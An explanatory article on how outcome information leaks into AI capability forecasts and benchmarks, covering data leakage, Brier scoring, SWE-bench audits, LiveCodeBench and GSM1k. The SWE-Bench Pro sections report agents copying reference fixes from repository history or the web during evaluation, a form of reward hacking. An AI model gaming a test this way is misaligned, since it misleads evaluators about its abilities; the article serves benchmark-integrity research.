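# Leakage of outcome information into AI capability forecasts and benchmarks

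## What it means for an outcome to leak into a forecast

Outcome leakage occurs when information about a result reaches the forecaster, or the test that scores the forecast, even though it would not have been available on the date the forecast is meant to represent. For example, a bookmaker who still takes bets after a race has finished lets people bet on a result they could already know. In artificial intelligence (AI), leakage affects both forecasts of what future systems will be able to do and tests of whether an AI system can predict world events. Researchers often check both against past events to avoid waiting for future ones, but the outcomes of past events are already available.

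Leakage need not involve cheating. Someone prepares a dataset, picks some questions or runs a web search, and the outcome comes along unnoticed.

### Data leakage in machine learning

Machine learning means fitting a statistical model to many past examples so that it can give answers for new ones. People who built such models for shops and hospitals had trouble with leakage long before anyone used chatbots to forecast events. Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, defined it as the introduction of information about the target (the quantity to be predicted) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". An input can be accurate and in the database but not legitimately available, because nobody would have it when the model must answer.

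Whether a forecast can legitimately use a piece of data depends mostly on the data's date. In a lecture recorded in mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012), Claudia Perlich, one of Kaufman's co-authors, said that predictions should use only data that existed beforehand, with a timestamp on every entry and a cutoff strictly before the event. Her examples show how easily people break this rule. In a contest to identify an online shop's big spenders, the winning model relied on whether the customer had received free shipping. Free shipping is a consequence of a big order, so it doesn't help find the next big spender. At IBM, a team wanted to predict which companies would buy its WebSphere software, and the best predictor was the word "websphere" on a company's website. The team had collected the websites after the purchases, and a crawl captures only the current web, not earlier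 versions of it.

Removing the answer from the data does not always prevent leakage. In a 2008 contest on hospital records, the organisers deleted the diagnosis code for pneumonia, put "-1" in its place and moved the remaining codes to the left. A record containing only "-1" must therefore have belonged to a patient with pneumonia and no other diagnosis. This clue was enough to win the contest. *Medical Data Mining*, the winners' account by Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, lists information leakage first among the topics they drew from the contest.

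The usual way to catch a model that has only memorised its examples is to test it on data set aside from training. Perlich explained in an interview, Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*, that this fails to catch leakage because the test data come from the same faulty dataset and have the same fault. The model passes the test and then performs terribly in use. A suspiciously good result is often a sign of leakage. One contest entry predicted whether the American stock index would rise or fall with a score of 0.999, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

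Scientists who adopted machine learning ran into the same trouble on a large scale. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. They sort leakage into eight types under three headings:

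- The researcher fails to keep training data and test data apart.
- The model uses an illegitimate input, such as blood-pressure drugs as a clue to high blood pressure.
- The test data differ from the cases about which the scientist makes the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan put temporal leakage here, where a model learns from data later than the data on which it is tested.

They also reanalyzed the studies of civil war prediction that had reported a large advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leaks.

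Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, object that such a wide definition mixes leakage with ordinary bias, because an unrepresentative test set gives a misleading score without passing any knowledge to the model. The objection is fair. A set of forecasting questions with too much politics in it gives a lopsided score without leaking anything. But if somebody chose the questions knowing how they had turned out, the outcomes shaped the test, and that counts as outcome leakage.

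### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark might consist of several hundred programming problems, each with an automatic check.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses the question of whether a country will enter a recession by the last quarter of 2023. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a language model would have answered it in June of that year. The as-of date, here 1 June 2023, is the latest date from which the forecast may use information. The training cutoff is the date when a model's training data end, according to its developer. If the cutoff is April 2024, the model was probably trained on news reports of how the economy did, so the question is open to leakage. If the cutoff is March 2023, the model should not have learned the outcome in training.

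In a live test, the researcher asks a model about a future outcome, such as next year's economic growth, stores the answer and waits. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, but it can take months or years, by which time developers have usually moved on to other models. Backtests are appealing because they avoid the wait. The researcher asks a question as though it were still, say, June 2023, and can score the answer at once because the outcome is already known.

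A temporal split divides questions or models by date. For example, a researcher might fit a method on questions settled by the end of 2022, then test it on questions from 2023. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that splitting data at random when they span a period of time is likely to make results look too good, because the training set then contains information from the future.

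### Forecasts about AI and forecasts by AI

A capability forecast predicts how well future AI systems will do on a task or benchmark, for example that a model will solve nine in ten problems on a given coding test by the end of next year. The forecast may come from a person, a panel of experts or a curve fitted to earlier scores. An AI forecaster, by contrast, is an AI system that gives probabilities for events in the world, such as a recession. Outcomes can leak into a capability forecast made in hindsight through the analyst, who knows how later models scored, and into an AI forecaster's predictions through its training text or whatever it finds by searching.

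Leakage into benchmarks can also distort capability forecasts, because some benchmarks measure how well AI systems forecast. A leaky backtest overstates what a current model can do. Extrapolating from such scores to predict when AI will overtake the best human forecasters carries the same error into a capability forecast. Paleka and colleagues wrote their paper because some studies had already suggested that language models rival people at forecasting, based on results that leakage may have inflated.

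Some questions are of both kinds. Starting in May 2023, users of the prediction market Manifold bet on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. An AI forecaster that answers this question is making a capability forecast.

### The Brier score, with and without a hint

Researchers commonly score probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

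(probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) collected 150 questions from prediction markets. The opening market prices had a score of 0.215 on the 144 questions that could be scored. On hard questions, even well-informed forecasts may be only slightly better than answering 50%.

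Two people with the same knowledge and judgement would each give the recession a 30% chance. The first forecasts 30%. The recession comes, and the forecast scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. The second has glimpsed a headline from later in the year, half remembers it, and forecasts 65%, which scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. The hint moved the forecast halfway to the truth and removed three quarters of the penalty. Zhang and Stadie derive a general formula for this effect.

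A forecaster with no leaked information who gives an event a 30% chance may have made no mistake even if the event happens, since events with a true chance of 30% happen three times in ten. Over ten such questions, this forecaster's squared error is 0.49 on three and 0.09 on seven, an average of 0.21, and no other constant answer would do better on average. If a second forecaster gets an equally strong hint about the outcome of every question, and so answers 65% when the event is coming and 15% when it is not, the average error drops to 0.0525. That record looks like excellent forecasting, but the improvement comes from the hints.

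If both forecasters are asked about next year, neither has any headlines to half remember, so both say 30% and can expect a score of about 0.21. Their earlier scores differed only because of access to information about the past, so the 0.1225 doesn't measure skill at forecasting future events.

### Where the outcome gets in

An outcome can enter a forecast or a benchmark at six points.

- Training data. Text written after the as-of date but before the training cutoff can carry the outcome into a model. The question itself need not appear there. Zhang and Stadie point out that later events produce both the outcome and the articles about it, so a model can absorb the result from ordinary news. The narrower term contamination covers the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in the training data.
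- The test environment. An AI system that has to repair a fault in a program may find the finished repair elsewhere on the same machine.
- The choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, since otherwise the visitor could not yet know how to mark it.
- The choice of method or trend. An analyst who tries five curves on past scores and keeps the one that fits has used the results to pick the curve, even if no result after the as-of date went into fitting it. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which compared leaks across 2,047 datasets, suggests that selection of this sort deserves more worry than technical slips in preparing the data. Leakage through screening had a standardised effect of 0.27, against 0.08 for a common preparatory step.
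- The timing of the forecast. A survey may stay open for weeks while the result it asks about becomes public, and people who answer late are then reporting news.
- Retrieved documents. Many AI forecasters search the web, and a filter on publication dates is a weak barrier. A preview of a football match keeps its old date after an editor has rewritten it as a match report. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the questions had settled, the results all but stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite the date filters.

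The remedy for a leak depends on where it occurs. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes leakage through inputs from leakage stored in a model's weights, the numbers set by training. A researcher can inspect retrieved documents and discard some of them, but cleaning the dataset can't remove information already stored in the weights.

### Recent knowledge that is allowed

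A forecaster who has read the newspapers up to 31 May 2023 will usually do better on the recession question than one who stopped reading in January, and that advantage is legitimate. Zhang and Stadie therefore divide a backtest score into skill, leakage and recency. Recency is their term for a model's legitimate knowledge of the period around its training cutoff. The training data cover that period more densely, but the knowledge goes stale as time passes. Recency and leakage both depend on the same cutoff date, so they can be hard to tell apart. A model may do worse on later questions only because its knowledge has aged, and an auditor can mistake that drop for a sign that answers to the earlier questions leaked.

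In practice, someone has to decide document by document what counts as leakage. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for backtesting AI forecasters, counts a search result as leakage if it states a fact that came about after the forecast's cutoff, but permits schedules, predictions and speculation. A June forecast may therefore use an announcement that the statistics office will publish growth figures in October, but not the figures themselves. This rule is workable but slightly lenient, because an October article that only speculates about a recession still reflects what economists learned over the summer, which was not available in June.

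Information that was available on the as-of date can still spoil a comparison. The market price on that date was public, so a forecaster who reads it has not seen the outcome. But a model that copies the price will match the market without any forecasting ability of its own. Paleka and colleagues note that this makes a comparison between the model and human forecasters circular. Tao and colleagues therefore hide such prices from the models they test.

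## SWE-bench Verified: answers in the training data and in the test environment

SWE-bench is a benchmark of 2,294 software problems that programmers had solved in public before the benchmark existed. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took the problems from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project on GitHub has a repository, which holds the code and a record of every past change. Users report bugs in "issues". A programmer then proposes a fix, often with new tests, and the project's maintainers merge the fix if they accept it.

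Jimenez and colleagues turned this history into tasks in three steps:

1. They collected about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 popular projects written in the Python programming language.
2. They kept the merged changes that resolved an issue and also altered the project's tests.
3. They ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept the cases in which at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it.

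The AI system receives the text of the issue and the code from just before the fix. It has to write a patch (a set of edits to the code) without seeing the tests. It solves the task if the failing tests now pass and the other tests still pass. The programmer's original fix is called the gold patch.

Each task is thus a small backtest. Its as-of date is just before the maintainers merged the fix, and a current model's training cutoff is usually years later. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that half of the issues in the most widely used version of the benchmark date from 2020 or earlier, and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. They think it is safe to assume that all current models have trained on these projects, including the later changes to them.

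In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing scores on fixes from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both. Claude 2, for example, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. They found this promising, but the scores were so low that the comparison could hardly have revealed much memorisation. Claude 2 had the best result in the ordinary setting, where models weren't told which files to edit, and it solved only 1.96% of the tasks.

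### How the score came to track risk

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI then assembled 500 of the remaining tasks into SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

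OpenAI wanted a reliable score because it used the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking whether its models are becoming dangerous. The ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. Leaked answers make a model look more autonomous than it is, and unfair tests hide some of its ability. OpenAI warned at the launch that large models had probably seen the tasks in training.

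Other developers soon reported their SWE-bench Verified scores whenever they released a model. Forecasters used the benchmark too. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, describes a survey in which 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025 on several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified.

### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI, to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, audited 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

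- Narrow tests (35.5%) accept only one way of writing the fix. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions this name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- Wide tests (18.8%) cover behaviour that the task description leaves out. One fix to the mathematics package SymPy resolved three separate issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.
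- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other problems.

Narrow tests also helped to expose memorisation, because some are almost impossible to pass without knowing the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django 4.1 did add the parameter. The code in the task predates that release, so GPT-5.2 was using information from after the as-of date, which it could have learned from the 4.1 release notes.

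OpenAI then tested its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorised fixes. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to get the model being tested to reproduce them. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much information about the task each reply contained beyond what the prompt had supplied. Because GPT-5 could have revealed the answer in its questions, a second judge checked the strongest cases for this.

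All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given a fragment of an issue, GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and wrote the exact condition that the fix had added. Gemini received only a task's ID and returned details of the description along with the corrected line of code. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but this is weaker evidence that it had seen the fix. The fix had deleted those lines, so Claude could have learned them from the older code.

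OpenAI published examples from the probing but no count of affected tasks. The examples show that the models had memorised some answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, advised other developers to do the same and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

### Is 84% the ceiling?

The audit implies a limit on the score. In whole tasks, 59.4% of 138 is 82. If nobody can solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the best honest score is

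(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

Yet Epoch AI counted 87% of the tasks as solved by at least one of the many models it had run. That would be 435 of the full 500 tasks, 17 more than the 418 that should be solvable. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the tasks, so the exact overlap between the solved tasks and those that should not be solvable is uncertain. A single model may also have exceeded the 418-task limit (83.6%), since Codesota's *SWE-bench*, a third-party score tracker, lists 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

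Memorisation could explain the excess. If the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are all among the 82, a model that solved those and every sound task would score 449 out of 500, or 89.8%. But a model could also solve a nearly impossible task by luck, because it can sometimes guess a function's name from the project's conventions. A count of tasks solved by *any* model includes every model's lucky guesses.

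The ceiling may also be higher than OpenAI's figures suggest. In an earlier report published by Epoch AI, Brand and Denain estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems had solved and judged 14 of them invalid, a rate of 35%. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gives 10%. An error rate of 5–10% would put the ceiling at 90–95%, so a system could score 87% without memorisation.

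Most of this disagreement seems to come from how the reviewers judged a task. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were flawed, the total would be 48, or just under 10% of the benchmark, which matches the top of Brand and Denain's range. OpenAI had more reviewers per task and a second team to confirm their findings, so its count deserves more weight. Still, a lower error rate would not explain the `edit_only` case, because some tasks can have both fair tests and memorised answers.

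OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had failed at least some of the time, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Some of the 362 tasks it did not audit may have tests so weak that a wrong fix passes, and others may have narrow tests that o3 passed because it remembered the fix. The sample suits a search for unfair tests, but it is a poor one for measuring memorisation because a model tends to solve the tasks it has memorised, and selecting for failure leaves many of those out.

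### Estimates of the effect of memory

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) tried to measure memorisation across the whole benchmark in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* They gave two Claude models only the text of an issue and asked which files the fix would change. A model should find this nearly impossible without access to the project or a list of its files. Claude 3.5 named every correct file for 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 12% of the issues in BeetleBox, which come from other popular Python projects, and 12% of recent issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that adds new tasks continually.

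Part of the gap may be because SWE-bench Verified has easier tasks. Most of its fixes are small, and naming all the files is easier when there is only one. Requiring at least one correct file, rather than all of them, should remove most of that advantage. Under that criterion, Claude 3.5 still scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified, against 43% on BeetleBox and 34% on the recent SWE-rebench issues.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, first had human experts do the kind of probing OpenAI had done. The experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and noted anything the model added from memory. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, the models reproduced parts of the actual patch or its tests.

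The researchers then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code within files and rewriting passages near the bug without changing what the program did. A model that could fix the original bug should still be able to fix the disguised one, unless it relied on familiar names.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
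| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The new names caused most of the drop in scores, and rewording the issues caused almost none. To check whether the changes had simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied them to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them with or without the changes. This is a sensible control, but it covers only one model, whose low score left little room for a drop.

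The disguise removes the benefit of both remembering a particular fix and knowing the codebase, so these losses of 6 to 14 points are a poor measure of leakage alone. A model that remembers the fix has the answer, but knowing how the code was laid out before the as-of date is legitimate. Any experienced Django programmer, for example, would have the same advantage on Django tasks. The models also keep most of their scores under the disguise, which makes it hard to argue that they were merely reciting fixes.

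### Fixes left in the test environment

A model with no memory of a fix may still find it during the test. Current systems take SWE-bench as agents, running commands on a computer, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Each task comes with a copy of the repository, including the record of past changes. That record should stop just before the fix, but in many copies it included later changes, so an agent that searched it could read the programmer's solution. An agent with internet access could also find the merged fix on GitHub.

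Several developers saw this in their own runs. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that, during training and evaluation experiments, took the fix for a Django task from the project's history and edited the code to match. Poolside, which develops coding models, found the problem in all four agent benchmarks it used, according to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

The most detailed counts come from SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks work in the same way. In 2026 the software company Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. The auditor saw the model find the solution on the web in 57% of all runs and search the project's history in 9%. Cursor then deleted the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark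 again. Scores fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Opus 4.8 and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model.

The score for Opus 4.8 dropped much less than one would expect from the 63% figure. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of its 87 points, so if it could have solved none of those tasks alone, it would have scored around 32% under the stricter setup. It scored 73.0%, which means it had looked up many answers it could have worked out. Counting copied answers therefore overstates how much the score was inflated, and a second run with the leak closed is a better measure of the inflation.

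Cursor sells coding tools, competes with the makers of some of the models it tested, and recommends private benchmarks such as its own in the same article, but its own model lost the most points. A more important caveat is that blocking the internet also removes legitimate help, such as documentation, so the drop may not be due to leakage alone. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents looked for fixes more often when told to work without stopping.

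Models differ a great deal in this respect. In Cursor's runs, the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that a separate audit by Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, also found the full history inside SWE-Bench Pro's test environments. Datacurve's figures, as reported by AI Engineer (2026), put the rate of attempts to recover a fix from the history at 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT models. The figures count attempts whether or not they succeeded, which may explain why Opus 4.6 searched the history so often in Datacurve's audit but gained so little in Cursor's runs. The exact number of runs behind Datacurve's figures is unclear.

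The basic repair is to delete every change made after the issue from the repository's history and to cut off internet access. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes both measures, but Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The benchmark's maintainers have also removed the later history from their official copies, but old copies are still in use. Jain notes, for example, that Cursor's copy predated the repair. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses in its version of SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that official copies elsewhere may still be open and that stronger models may find other ways in. The *Maco-RL* developers, for instance, also had to remove installed copies of the finished software and duplicate source folders.

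### SWE-Bench Pro and the withdrawn recommendation

The data company Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to resist contamination. The benchmark's 1,865 tasks are divided into three sets (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). The 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected these licences to discourage companies from training on the projects' code. Scale AI keeps another 858 tasks private so that it can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The remaining 276 tasks come from the private code of start-ups.

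Scores were far lower on the private commercial code, where GPT-5 solved 15.7% of the tasks, compared with 41.8% of the public ones. Contamination or harder problems could explain the gap, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The licences also did not prevent an agent from looking up a public fix during the test.

OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026. Its probing had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation there, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. By July, OpenAI had changed its mind. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

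Anyone who extended that trend to forecast coding ability would also have been projecting the effects of test setup and access to known fixes. The test setup alone can change the score substantially. Codesota reports a score of about 23% for GPT-5 on the benchmark, while Deng and colleagues report 41.8% for the same model. Access to known fixes can add another 14 to 21 points, if Cursor's two largest drops are typical.

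In this second audit, OpenAI screened all the public tasks instead of starting from one model's failures. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

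If all of those tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 70%, but the leading one had reached 80.3%. Some broken tasks can be passed because their tests are so lax that they accept an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Leaving those out raises the ceiling to about 75%, still below the top score. Lucky guesses, memorised details, retrieved fixes, and tasks that are unfair but still solvable could each explain the remaining gap.

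Scale AI and its partner Reflection AI have since rebuilt the public set. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89 (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). Their reviewers corrected 18 task descriptions that gave away parts of the solution or the tests, which a model could exploit without having memorized the solution or searching for it. They also found that one leading model had copied the solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks are 15.6% of the original 731, close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's test.

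The new version removes the later history, lets an agent contact only the model that runs it, and grades each patch on a fresh copy of the project. Under these rules Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so unfair tests no longer limit the best systems' scores. Dan and colleagues caution that the fixes were public before any of the tested models existed, so an agent could still remember a fix that the rules stop it from looking up.

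## LiveCodeBench: dated questions and checks for contamination

One way to stop models from relying on memorized answers is to test them on questions newer than the models. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, makes this possible by recording when each problem first appeared.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes its problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, three websites that hold regular programming contests. By May 2024 it had 511 problems from the previous year: 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces. The model reads a description with a few examples of inputs and correct outputs, then writes a program. To pass, the program must succeed on every test for that problem, about 17 on average. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and its score is the share that passed.

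### Scores before and after the cutoff

The contest date allows a simple check for contamination:

1. Find the model's training cutoff, or use its release date if the developer has not published a cutoff.
2. Sort the problems into those from before that date and those from after it.
3. Compare the two scores. The model can't have seen the later problems in training, so a much higher score on the earlier ones suggests that it had seen some of those.

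In LiveCodeBench's 2024 results, some models scored much lower on newer problems. One DeepSeek model, released in September 2023, solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4o's LeetCode score fell for problems from November 2023 onwards, around its stated training cutoff.

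Harder problems are an unlikely explanation for the drops. GPT-4 Turbo had a cutoff of April 2023, before the first problem in the set, and its scores should also have fallen if the newer problems had been much harder, but they did not change drastically over the months. The drops also occurred mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder stayed fairly steady, which suggests that LeetCode problems had entered the training data. DeepSeek's developers conceded that this might have happened. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so a single month's score is unreliable, but a fall from 60% to almost zero is too large to be chance. Zhang and Stadie later used the benchmark as a known case of contamination to check their own methods.

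A fair comparison between models needs problems newer than every model's cutoff. Jain and colleagues used the 349 problems from September 2023 onwards, which left out the ones DeepSeek's models had probably seen. GPT-4o had a cutoff a month or two later, so it may still have had a small advantage.

The new problems also changed the ranking of models. On HumanEval+, an older benchmark with a fixed set of short programming problems, a small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% and beat Google's Gemini Pro. On LiveCodeBench's easy problems, it scored 26.3% and did considerably worse than Gemini Pro. Jain and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which training improves a model's score on one benchmark without a matching gain elsewhere.

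### LiveCodeBench in 2026

Dated questions protect against leakage only while someone keeps adding new ones. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) downloaded the public LiveCodeBench results in October 2026 for *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. The set had grown to 1,055 problems, but the newest were from April 2025. By then many models had later cutoffs, such as December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. The set has no problems from after these cutoffs, so nobody can use it to compare these models' scores on problems from before and after. DeepSeek-V3.1 has a cutoff of March 2025, and only the 12 problems from April 2025 are newer than that.

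The leading models also now score so close together that Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new ones. Its *LiveCodeBench* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.52%, 0.74 points (about eight problems) ahead of Claude Fable 5. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 43.44%.

LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder benchmark from a group of programming olympiad medallists, continually adds new problems from Codeforces and major competitions. It rates each model as if it were a contestant, on a scale from about 800 for novices to about 3,800 for the best humans. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a collection of published scores, lists ratings of 2,887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2,176 for GPT-5. New problems help prevent contamination only if the rating excludes problems from before the model's training cutoff.

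### Searching for traces of the test

When no questions are newer than the model, auditors have to look for signs that it was trained on the old ones. The most direct method is to search the training data for the wording of the questions. A program splits each question into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and flags the question if enough of them appear in the data.

One problem in GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, begins "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week." That sentence contains eight runs of five consecutive words. A web page that says "Twice a week, James sends two friends three pages each" shares none of them but reveals just as much about the problem. Developers often search for shared runs of words to remove test questions before training, so the copies that survive are mostly ones the search can't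 find. Outside auditors usually can't run such a search, because most developers of leading models keep their training data secret.

A likelihood test does not need the training data. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and it tends to give higher probabilities to text that it has seen before. The auditor feeds a test question to the model, takes the logarithm of the probability of each piece, adds these up and divides by the number of characters, c:

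(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to piece xᵢ given all the pieces before it. The result is negative, and a value closer to zero means the text is more predictable to the model.

A model can predict plain text whether or not it has seen it. An auditor can compare the question with text known to be unseen, but such text is usually newer, and the test may detect only the difference in age. Zhang and Stadie cite research in which tests of this kind did little better than guessing on very large training sets. The tests' earlier successes had come from a difference in dates between the seen and unseen texts.

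An order test avoids the problem of predictable text by comparing a file of questions with shuffled versions of itself. The auditor measures the likelihood a model assigns to the published file and to, say, 99 random reorderings. If the order of the questions is arbitrary and the model never trained on the file, the published order has a 1% chance of being the most likely of the 100. The test detects only copies that kept the original order, so it misses questions that reached the model one at a time, for example through forum posts.

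To use marker strings, often called canary strings, the makers of a benchmark must plan ahead and put a long random sequence of characters into every file of the test. Developers can then throw out any document that contains the sequence before they train a model. An auditor can also give the model the first half of the sequence and see whether it produces the rest. If it does, the model has almost certainly trained on a document containing the marker, though that could have been an article about the marker with no test questions. A bigger weakness is that people copy questions without the marker, and the filter misses those copies.

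### GSM1k, a new version of an old test

Finding a copy with one of these checks does not show how much the copy raised the score. One way to estimate this is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and see whether models do worse on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

Human annotators wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the answers differed. After a quality audit, they selected problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. These 1,205 problems make up GSM1k.

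People could hardly tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new problems were not harder for humans. Two older models whose training data predates GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

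Scores fell by up to 8 points on the new problems. (A summary by Scale Labs gives 13, probably from an earlier version of the analysis.) Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did better on the old test, whereas the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no gap. Even the models with large gaps had not simply memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

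The top models could have seen GSM8K in training and still show small gaps, because a model that can solve nearly every problem gains little from remembering the answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards this explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. This kind of comparison can measure how much a score is inflated, but it can miss exposure that no longer raises the score.

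The researchers also ran the likelihood test and found that models that assigned GSM8K a higher likelihood tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral had the highest and lowest likelihoods of any model, yet their gaps were similar. Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, had a high likelihood and hardly any gap. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps and a fairly low likelihood. Its training included feedback on the individual steps of a solution, and the researchers suspect that this feedback passed on GSM8K's solutions even if the problems themselves were not in the training data.

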